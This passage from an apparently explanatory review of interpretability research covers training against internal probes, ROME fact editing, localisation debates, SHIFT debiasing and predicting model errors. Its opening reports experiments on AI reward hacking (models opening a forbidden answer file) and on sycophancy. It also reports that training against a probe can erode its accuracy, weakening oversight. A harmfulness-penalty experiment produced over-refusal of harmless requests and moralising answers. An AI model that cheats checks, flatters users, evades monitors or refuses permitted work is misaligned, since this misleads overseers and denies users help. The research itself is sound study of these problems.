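With $\lambda = 0.4$, suppose two attempts both earn the full reward of 1. If the one that opened the file has a score of 1 and the honest one has a score of −1, their new rewards are 0.6 and 1.4, so training favours honesty. (The actual $\lambda$ shrinks when rewards within a group barely differ.)

Training with an internal direction almost eliminated cheating within about ten updates. By the end, the model solved 96–98% of the problems honestly. A random direction had no effect on cheating, and discarding every attempt that opened the file worked in only one of three runs. The effect carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden answer file, which were not used in training. The model trained with ordinary rewards opened that file 99% of the time, while the models trained with an internal direction opened it at most 0.4% of the time.

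This experiment ties a detection score to behaviour that can be checked without a probe, by counting how often the model opens a file. However, it did not test the obvious alternative, a rule that reduces the reward whenever the model opens the file. An online experiment, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, makes the general point that probes add little when the cheating is already visible in the output. It also found that subtle cheating, where probes would help most, almost never appeared during training. In the probe's favour, a direction computed from examples of cheating on software tasks also worked on the number puzzles, which a rule about one file could not do.

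### Choosing a direction for training

Fel and colleagues also penalise a model for relying on a concept. Let $s(z)$ be the model's score for an answer, such as "waterbird", as a function of the activation $z$, and let $v$ be the concept's direction. One version of the penalty is

$$\omega = \mathbb{E}\left[(\nabla s(z)\cdot v)^2\,(z\cdot v)^2\right]$$

The first factor is large when moving along $v$ would change the answer, and the second when the concept is strongly present.

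The test used photographs in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the labels matched the bird and the background equally well. The measure of success was accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, which was about 90% when $v$ was a difference of averages and about 80% when it was the direction of a trained probe.

The network with two numbers shows how a probe's direction could fail here. If the model's score is $h_1 + h_2$ and the probe's direction is (1, −1), moving along that direction never changes the score, so the penalty is zero even though the score depends on the concept.

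The flattery experiment is the most relevant to the reply about prompts. Training OLMo 3 7B on pairs of better and worse answers made it much more likely to abandon its answer when a user objected, yet a language model found signs of flattery in less than 1% of the pairs. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs helped only slightly. The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it as a habit. Both this and gentler training reduced flattery, but they also lost some of the benefits of training.

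Penalising reliance on a flattery direction kept the behaviour near its earlier level and preserved nearly all of the benefits. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Using an internal direction therefore succeeded where filtering and a training prompt failed. But the alternatives all changed the training, so telling the finished model to stand by correct answers might also have worked.

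### What training does to the detector

A probe's accuracy before training may be a poor predictor of its accuracy afterwards. In the cheating experiment, the original probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.98. When the researchers let training adjust the activations directly to lower the probe's score, its accuracy fell to 0.57, close to guessing. The model had still stopped cheating, and a newly trained probe reached at least 0.97. When training could affect the score only by changing which attempts the model made, the original probe's accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

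Booth notes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that some researchers consider training on internal signals taboo because they risk losing the ability to monitor the model. Booth puts the tested models at roughly 1/300 the size of frontier systems. According to Booth, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, thinks the technique could be a breakthrough, but that its practical use will depend partly on whether the gains justify the work of finding and interpreting the internal patterns.

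The experiment on harmful answers shows that training a model on a detector's score can have unwanted effects even when the detector stays accurate. Fel and colleagues calculated the whole reward from a direction in a frozen copy of the original model. On a standard set of harmful requests, the harmfulness score of two models fell from about 0.70 to 0.01, and the original probe remained almost as accurate. But the models now refused 14–20% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. With longer training, their answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still received low harmfulness scores.

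## Editing as a test of where a behaviour is stored

Editing changes a model's weights, so its effects last, whereas steering works only while the experimenter intervenes. Editing also seems to depend more on knowing where a behaviour is stored. If a score indicates that a network stores a fact in certain components, changing the weights of those components should be the best way to change the fact. Researchers have also reasoned in the other direction, treating a successful edit as evidence that the network stores the fact in the edited components. Orgad and colleagues count targeted repairs among the most actionable results of interpretability, though they consider them not yet fully practical.

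### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced both a method for locating facts and a method for changing them. The locating method, causal tracing, runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the researcher records every activation.
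2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher copies one clean activation back in at a single layer and token position.

The tracing effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The restoration run is much like an interchange intervention whose source is the clean version of the same prompt, but it involves no high-level model with intermediate variables, and the researcher checks only whether the right answer comes back.

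In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. MLP layers seemed to matter more than attention at this token, with peak effects of 6.6 and 1.6 points respectively. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

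They tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory. Multiplying $W$ by a key, which represents the subject, returns a value, which represents what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Find the key $k_*$ by placing the subject after about 50 short random texts and averaging the vectors that enter $W$ at the subject's last token.
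2. Find a value $v_*$ by gradient descent, looking for an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change $W$ so that the key returns the new value:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$, which should be small if $k$ has little in common with the Space Needle.

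Meng and colleagues also built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert into models. On 7,500 of these, ROME made GPT-2 XL prefer the new answer in 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the model preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer also succeeded on every edited prompt, but the model then preferred the true answer for similar subjects only 40.4% of the time.

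Across the layers and tokens tested, ROME edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best around layer 18, close to where the tracing effects peaked. The researchers took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. But the editing and tracing results were both averages over many facts.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing an individual fact helps to choose the layer for editing it. They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured the tracing effect as the share of the probability lost to noise that they recovered by restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They used the token with the largest effect.

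They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. If the new answer has probability $p$ before the edit and $p'$ after it, the rewrite score is

$$\frac{p'-p}{1-p}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.97 scores about 0.97.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. A regression that used only the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

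ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the 94.7% of variance explained probably comes from failures at the last layer. Nearly every other edit succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But this ceiling can't account for the whole result, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with scores for paraphrases and for similar subjects, with GPT-2 XL, and with another dataset.

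The researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other editing problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left more for causal tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the researchers fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject. This problem has little practical use but is the one most like causal tracing.

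The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tracing effects and editing success can both peak in the middle layers when averaged over facts, even if a fact with an unusual tracing pattern is no easier to edit at the layer where its own tracing effect is largest. A researcher could use the averages to choose a middle layer to edit and gain nothing further from tracing each fact. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with showing that the subject's last token is important, which is where ROME works best on average.

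One interpretation is that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing measures where activations carry a fact while the model runs, whereas editing success measures where a change to the weights can alter the answer. The tracing results could therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to where to edit.

They also suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from others. Ignoring how later layers react to the edit, suppose that layers 15 to 17 add 6 points to the model's score for "Seattle" and an edit to layer 6 adds 10 points for "Paris". The model would answer "Paris", but if later training weakened the edit to 5 points, it would answer "Seattle" again. If overriding is common, checking the answer immediately after an edit is too weak a test of where the fact is stored.

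### Editing at random sites

A successful edit is weak evidence of where a behaviour is stored if edits elsewhere succeed just as often. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this for truthfulness in Alpaca, the model from the price-range study. They first repeated an earlier experiment, inference-time intervention, which uses probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and steers them towards truthful answers.

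The probes were trained to distinguish true from false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. For each of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, the researchers added to its output the difference between its average outputs for true and false answers. They scored the model's answers by truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, because a model that always declined to answer would be truthful but useless. Editing the selected heads worked much better than editing 16 random heads, across 16 random draws (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Many of the random sets had no noticeable effect.

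The same activations determined both which heads to edit and how to edit them, so this is weaker evidence that the selected heads are special than it looks. A head whose activations barely separate true from false answers will have a noisy steering direction, so steering it may work poorly even if a better edit at that head would succeed.

Wang and Veitch therefore used gradient descent to search for the best edit at each site. They trained on pairs of true and false answers with an objective that makes the true one more likely relative to the false one. If $o$ contains the outputs of all heads in a layer, $W_j$ is the matrix through which head $j$ writes to the activation, and $S$ is the set of heads they allowed to write the edit, then

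$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (a^\top o)\sum_{j\in S} W_j b_j$$

Training learns the vectors $a$ and $b_j$. The sum determines the direction of the change, and $a^\top o$ its strength.

These edits worked about as well at the 16 selected heads as fine-tuning the corresponding weights for all the heads. They often did as well at 16 random heads, including sets that had seemed useless before. When Wang and Veitch tried 24 random heads one at a time, 5 were as effective as fine-tuning all the heads, and none of the 5 had an accurate probe.

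The selected heads may still carry information about truthfulness, and they kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. But a successful edit gives no reason to prefer them over other heads. If changing unrelated heads can alter truthfulness, nobody could safely monitor it by watching only the selected ones.

The single-head edits were also less local than their name suggests. Each edit writes through only one head, but its strength can depend on every head in the layer, including the 31 it doesn't write through. The choice of head does seem to matter, since 19 of the 24 single heads did not match full fine-tuning, but the probes didn't identify the best ones.

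### Edits that survive harder tests

In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues argue that the disappointing results come partly from looking for the wrong components. They divide fact recall into two stages. In the lookup stage, MLPs add information about the subject to the activation. In the extraction stage, later components turn that information into an answer in the format the prompt requires.

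Methods such as causal tracing score components by their effect on the output, so Guo and colleagues expected them to favour components that extract facts. Editing those components might change how the model completes a sentence but still let it answer a multiple-choice question about the same fact, because it can retrieve the fact through other components.

They compared the approaches on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using CounterFact and a dataset of 1,567 athletes, each of whom plays one of three sports. For the athletes, they identified the lookup layers as those where probes for the sport suddenly became more accurate. For CounterFact, they first found the components that write directly to the answer, and then the MLPs that affect the answer through those components. They fine-tuned only the selected components to give the new answers, with the same number of trainable parameters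 for each localised method.

In one experiment, Guo and colleagues edited models to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a different sport. Only edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, where models edited this way gave the new sport over 40% more often than models with other edits. They then retrained each edited model on the original sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. The retraining recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. This would be expected if the other edits had mostly overridden the facts.

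The advantage was smaller in other tasks. When the researchers changed every basketball player's sport to golf, for example, most methods did about equally well. Retraining was uninformative there because a model that relearns basketball for half the players can reasonably infer it for the rest. On CounterFact, the old facts were too hard to relearn after any kind of edit, but edits to the lookup layers still did best on paraphrases and multiple-choice questions.

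Guo and colleagues also report that after edits based on output effects, probes could still read the original sport from early layers, with a peak accuracy of almost 100%. This is weaker evidence than the behavioural tests. An edit to later layers cannot change activations in earlier ones, so probes there will still detect the original sport whether or not the model's behaviour has changed.

These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues say they confirmed the earlier doubts about causal tracing. The results also give some support to causal abstraction, because a hypothesis about intermediate steps led to better edits than measuring effects on the output alone. But Guo and colleagues did not measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), so the results don't show that a higher IIA would have identified a better site to edit.

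Later work is divided. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) concluded from controlled experiments in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* that finding and changing specific parameters does not reliably remove knowledge. But *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reports that existing unlearning methods barely change the parameter vectors that encode a concept, and that directly deleting those vectors removes the knowledge and makes it harder for attackers to recover.

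This is hard to settle partly because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *LACUNA* by choosing the storage site themselves. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details about six groups of invented people. For each group, they let training change only a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. The task was then to make the model forget three groups and remember the other three.

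Precision here is an AUC that measures how well signs of editing separated the right weights from the others. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the existing method that was best at making the model forget, scored 0.515. A simple method that was given the location of the right weights and could edit only those scored 0.915.

Boglioni and colleagues next trained the edited models to answer questions about other people, then asked 200 times for each address the models had been edited to forget. The method given the location of the right weights leaked the fewest addresses, but SimNPO protected phone numbers and driver's licences equally well. The methods also used different training objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the edits were made.

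This is still fairly good evidence that when a fact is stored in specific weights, editing those weights can make forgetting more durable. Ordinary training does not confine facts in this way, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that a model may spread them widely. The experiment also defines location as a scattered set of individual weights rather than a layer or a subspace.

How well localisation works might also depend on the kind of behaviour. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests that it works better for facts because MLPs dominate factual recall, and MLP circuits tend to stay in place during further training. Skills that depend on attention may move to other components, which would make earlier localisation results misleading. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about location as one input to choosing which weights to change, and also considers whether that choice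 should change during unlearning.

### Removing a gender cue

Removing a cue from the profession classifier that Marks uses as a cautionary example raises the same issue. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) presents his team's method, SHIFT, which removes features while the model runs instead of changing its weights. Like weight editing, SHIFT is based on the assumption that finding the components responsible for a behaviour helps to change it.

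The training biographies described only male professors and female nurses. SHIFT has four steps:

1. Find the sparse autoencoder features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If desired, retrain the classifier on the same biographies with those features still removed.

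The classifier used activations from Pythia-70M. The researchers found 67 features and judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table includes the word-deletion baseline from a later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession.

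| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck, the main baseline | 83.3% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted, classifier at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 91.9% |

SHIFT worked as intended. The original classifier's output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, and SHIFT with retraining reduced this to 52.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

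How SHIFT compares with deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" depends somewhat on the layer. SHIFT used layer 4, where word deletion reached only 86.5%. Choosing layer 1 because it did better on balanced biographies would use information that the task withholds. Word deletion also requires knowing the unwanted cue in advance, whereas inspecting features can reveal one that nobody suspected.

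The post also tested where the useful features were. Removing only the 10 features immediately after the embedding layer, which mostly reflect individual words, gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Both removals helped, but removing the features closest to the input words helped more, which gives some support to Marks's worry about word deletion.

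### An editing test for causal abstraction

One could test a causal abstraction claim by making an interchange intervention permanent. Suppose the high-level model for questions about landmarks first finds the city, then uses it to find the country. Suppose also that distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a subspace for the city after some layer, at the landmark's last token, and that the subspace's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is high for questions about both cities and countries.

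Let $h_b$ be the activation there for the Space Needle, $h_s$ the activation for the Eiffel Tower, and $P$ the projection onto the subspace. The team can adapt ROME's formula to edit the MLP matrix that writes to this activation:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{P(h_s-h_b)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

For the key $k_*$, the edit adds $P(h_s-h_b)$ to the activation, which becomes $Ph_s+(I-P)h_b$. The interchange intervention produces the same activation, but the edit applies whenever a prompt mentions the Space Needle. In practice the match will be approximate, because the key varies slightly with the context. The new value comes from a real prompt instead of a search for any value that makes the model output "Paris", so the edit is less free to succeed through an unrelated mechanism than the optimised edits at random heads were.

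The high-level model then predicts more than one changed answer:

| Question after the edit | If the edit changes the city | If it only promotes the word "Paris" | If it turns the Space Needle into the Eiffel Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city is the Space Needle in? | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Which country is it in? | France | United States, or "Paris" | France |
| When did it open? | 1962 | 1962 | 1889 |
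| Which city is Pike Place Market in? | Seattle | Seattle | Seattle |

The team should ask each question in several phrasings and as multiple choice. The country question is the most important test of the claimed algorithm, because the edit never mentions France. *FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "superficial unlearning" for methods that leave connected knowledge in place or erase unrelated knowledge, and an edit can fail in the same two ways. The model need not change its answer when someone asks for a famous landmark in Seattle, because the high-level model goes only from landmark to city. Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits also work in one direction only.

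The high-level model makes no prediction about storage, but further training can test the claim about it. The team could edit the model to move 64 landmarks to false cities, retrain it on the true cities of 32, and count how many of the other 32 return to their original cities. The edits should move the landmarks to many different cities. If they all moved to Paris, the model could learn from the first 32 that none of the edited landmarks is really there, and the test would have the same flaw as the basketball player test. Training on unrelated facts would be a useful second check.

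A layer can have high IIA even if earlier layers wrote the city, so the team should project each layer's MLP output onto the subspace and measure how much it differs between landmarks in different cities. Edits to layers that write most of this difference should survive retraining better than edits of the same size to layers that write little of it. Edits of the same size in random subspaces would show how much of the success depends on using the located subspace.

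To test whether IIA helps choose where to edit, the team would repeat the analysis by Hase and colleagues with IIA in place of tracing effects. For each landmark and layer, it would measure IIA (the share of interchange interventions that succeed) and the share of changed answers that persist after rephrasing and retraining. It would then check whether IIA predicts this persistence better than the choice of layer alone. The immediate answer to the edited question would be a poor measure of success, because an edit at almost any layer can probably make the model output "Paris" once.

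## Predicting a model's errors on new inputs

Some users want to know when to distrust a model, rather than to change it. If a network computes its answers through the variables in a high-level model, those variables should often look different when the computation fails. Someone who has located them could predict errors without knowing the right answers. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

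### From a located variable to a prediction

One of their tasks was name completion, with prompts such as "Anna and Ben were working at the museum. Ben decided to give a book to". The researchers used DAS to find a subspace for the variable that records which name is right, the first or the second, training only on prompts that the model answered correctly. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, then works like this:

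1. Run the model on a new prompt and note its answer. If it says "Anna", the variable should have the value "first".
2. Take a prompt that the model is known to answer correctly, such as one in which Carla and David are working and Carla gives someone a key. The right answer is "David".
3. Copy the new prompt's activation in the subspace into this run, and check whether the answer changes to "Carla", the first name.
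4. Repeat with other known prompts. The score is the share of swaps that work.

For a new prompt $x$ and known prompts $b_1,\dots,b_k$,

$$\mathrm{score}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{N_{\mathrm{swap}}(b_i,x)=H_{v(x)}(b_i)\}$$

where $v(x)$ is the value implied by the model's own answer to $x$, and $H_{v(x)}(b_i)$ is the high-level model's output on $b_i$ with the variable set to that value. This is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for a single source prompt, except that the model's answer takes the place of the correct one. A low score suggests that the model did not reach its answer through the algorithm, so the answer is more likely to be wrong.

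The other method, value probing, needs less compute. It trains a linear classifier, again on prompts the model answered correctly, to predict the variable's value from the subspace, and uses the classifier's confidence as the score.

Neither method trains on wrong answers, which is useful when errors are rare. But the researchers still needed some wrong answers for validation, because they chose the layers and subspace sizes that best predicted errors on the validation data.

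Counterfactual simulation also fails to detect a variable that is clearly encoded but has the wrong value, though it can detect one that is missing or faint. If the model confuses the two names and clearly writes "second" to the subspace, it will answer "Ben", every swap will agree with that answer, and the score will be 1.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Besides name completion, Huang and colleagues used the price-range task, questions about which country a city is in, multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, and a task with instructions to pretend to know nothing about Harry Potter. They then made changes to the prompts that should not affect the algorithm, such as using a different currency symbol.

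For seven of the ten alterations, the table gives AUCs for telling right answers from wrong ones. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own output. The probe is a classifier trained on right and wrong answers, using activations at the last prompt token. The confidence and simulation figures are for whichever version did best.

| Prompts | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
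|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Price range, different currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Name completion | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Name completion, Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Country of a city | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Country of a city, template in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Country of a city, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
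| Exam questions | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Exam questions, distracting extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

On familiar prompts, the probe did about as well as simulation on most tasks. Its advantage on prices disappeared when the currency symbol changed, while simulation's performance fell only slightly. Simulation did best on eight of the ten alterations. Value probing was less consistent, scoring 0.78 on the new currency symbol but only 0.61 on Chinese names.

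The experiments on cities show that confidence can become a worse predictor of errors when the model makes more of them. When the example cities in the prompt were Vietnamese, the model's accuracy hardly fell, and confidence and simulation both had an AUC of 0.93. When the cities were Surinamese, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and the AUC for confidence dropped to 0.74, while simulation stayed at 0.93.

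Part of the gain comes from where the model is probed. For Chinese names, a correctness probe scored 0.61 at the last token and 0.81 at the located variable, and simulation raised this to nearly 1.00. For cities, moving the probe to the located variable worked almost as well as simulation. Simulation's score also depends on the scoring rule. With the new currency symbol, simulation scored only 0.62 when it used the probabilities of the first few output tokens instead of extracting the yes or no.

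Huang and colleagues also used familiar prompts to compare the IIA of many subspaces with how well each predicted errors. Subspaces with higher IIA predicted errors better until IIA approached 1, where the relation no longer held. Some early layers had a high IIA but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes those variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. This is fairly direct evidence that IIA is informative about a practical use. It also suggests that a team choosing between two subspaces with near-perfect IIA should compare how well they predict errors.

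### Tests on other models and tasks

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) adapted both methods to code. A language model judged whether a program was correct, and the predictors estimated whether its verdict was right. When the programming language changed, value probing on Qwen3-Coder-30B had an AUC 0.09 higher than the model's confidence and 0.04 higher than the best predictor that didn't use a causal subspace. On gpt-oss-20b no method was clearly best, and none of these predictors transferred reliably from one set of programming problems to another.

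Campos and colleagues attribute the gain on Qwen to the learned subspace rather than to the interventions. Their high-level model also had only one variable, "this program is correct", which determines the verdict. Success therefore supports the claim that the subspace holds the verdict, but provides little evidence about how the language model checks code.

A network may also fail because it doesn't use a computation it has. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87% in digits, 36% in English words and 7% in Italian words. For each model, they found the units that mattered most for sums in digits, then measured how much the same units contributed to each sum in words.

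The answer was almost always wrong when those units contributed little, and more likely, but not certain, to be right when they contributed a lot. This makes sense if the units are necessary for the answer but later steps can still go wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted errors about as well as the units' contribution did in English, and better in Spanish and Italian. The units still added some information beyond that uncertainty. De Varda and colleagues do not claim to know which algorithm the units implement.

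Harder reasoning may be much less predictable. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad problem would still solve altered versions of it. In a trial on one model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody has a detailed high-level model of how a network solves such problems, so it is hard to see how counterfactual simulation could be applied to more than a small part of the reasoning.

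### Knowing where an explanation holds

An explanation that fails on many inputs can still be useful if we know which ones. Suppose a model checks 1,000 prices, 700 written in digits and 300 in words, and an algorithm describes the model perfectly only on the prices in digits. The model is right on 98% of the prices in digits and 70% of those in words, so it makes 14 errors with digits and 90 with words. Someone who rechecks only the 300 prices in words will catch 90 of the 104 errors, while rechecking 300 prices at random would catch about 31.

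If swaps succeed only when both prompts use digits, the overall IIA is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. That looks like a failed explanation, although IIA is 1.00 among the 700. Without the boundary, the explanation would give no help in deciding what to recheck. (Here one could also find the boundary by counting past errors, so interpretability would be worth the effort only where the boundary is harder to see.)

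*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looks for the largest set of inputs among which every swap succeeds. This standard is strict because one failed swap is enough to keep two inputs out of the same set. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) relaxes it and allows different algorithms for different inputs. For example, when adding three numbers, a network might start with the first two if the first number is small and with the last two if it is larger.

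Their method tests each algorithm on every pair of inputs, in both directions. It then builds the largest group of inputs it can find on which one algorithm reaches a chosen IIA, sets those inputs aside, and repeats. Any inputs left over are assigned to a trivial model, which is always faithful because it specifies no intermediate steps. The strength of the hypothesis is the share of inputs assigned to nontrivial algorithms, and it usually falls as the required IIA rises.

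Pîslar and colleagues applied this to versions of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers or evaluate logical expressions. On the logic task, when every swap had to succeed, single algorithms covered at most about half of the 64 inputs, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. When an IIA of 0.8 was enough, single algorithms covered all the inputs. Some of the improvement may be luck, because the same swaps were used to form the groups and to score them. Also, the groups are lists of inputs, so they don't show which algorithm would apply to an input outside the list.

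Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add a classifier that assigns new inputs to a group. They gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and asked about one of them. They hypothesized that the model finds the position of the relevant statement and retrieves the answer from there. The hypothesis held mainly for the first three positions and the last. For new prompts assigned to the well-explained group, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 90% when the assignment used a rule based on position and 98% when it used a classifier based on sparse autoencoder features.

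However, the model answered over 98% of all prompts correctly, so it must usually have been right in the middle positions too. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) models such behaviour as a mixture of the positional mechanism and two others. A failed explanation signals a likely error only if the model has no other reliable way to get the answer.

High scores within a group can also be uninformative. In another experiment, a subspace for a city's language had an overall IIA of 14%, but about 98% among English-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so an intervention with no effect would score 100%. The paper rightly concludes that the subspace does not represent language in general.

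### Does prediction answer the charge of triviality?

Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted alignment map can fit any algorithm to any network that solves the same task. This seems to make the claim that a network implements an algorithm trivial. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept much of this in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. In their view, even a contrived map shows how one could in principle control the network, and they are inclined to call that implementation. But they don't think every true claim of implementation explains much.

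Their reason is that people rarely want to explain only the behaviour they have already seen. They have observed a small sample and may want to know how the system will behave after further training, and most tasks have vague boundaries. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way that two faces do. If she does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, whatever in her brain seemed to represent "same" represented at most "same expression".

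The same argument applies to a network given a new currency symbol, which it has to turn into the right value of the right variable. A map that has little to do with how the network works gives no reason to expect that the network will do this. Geiger and colleagues cite the results on error prediction as evidence that linear maps can do better.

Prediction is also connected to representation. On one account, a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. The last condition is hard to apply. If a network treats one unequal pair as equal, an algorithm with that mistake built in will fit the network perfectly. To call it a mistake, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well. One possible reason to prefer it is that simpler algorithms tend to predict better.

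Requiring an explanation to predict errors may be too strict for some purposes, since a team studying a finished model on a fixed set of inputs may only need to control it. For anyone who wants to rely on an explanation beyond those inputs, the requirement is a good partial answer to the theorem. It excludes maps that have memorised their training data, such as the one that fitted an untrained network until the names changed. The theorem also assumes that the network solves the task, so its guarantee doesn't cover the inputs that the network gets wrong, which are the ones that matter for predicting errors.

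The map still needs to be restricted when it is used to predict errors, because a powerful enough map could solve the task itself and flag every answer that differs from its own. It would predict errors very well even if the network represented none of the algorithm's variables. To check for this, one could fit the same kind of map to an untrained network's activations and see whether it predicts the trained network's errors equally well.

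### What prediction reveals that steering and editing do not

Steering and editing overwrite a variable or the weights that produce it, so they can succeed even if the network computes the variable poorly on unfamiliar inputs. Predicting errors depends on what the network does without intervention. The weakness of prediction is that a variable can predict errors without causing them.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The training data fitted two rules, one based only on counting the parentheses and one that also requires correct nesting. Models in which some attention heads tracked nesting on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new strings where the rules disagree. But when the researchers removed these heads' attention patterns, models with the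 more common type of head followed the nesting rule more often, so in those models the patterns had been suppressing the rule whose use they predicted.

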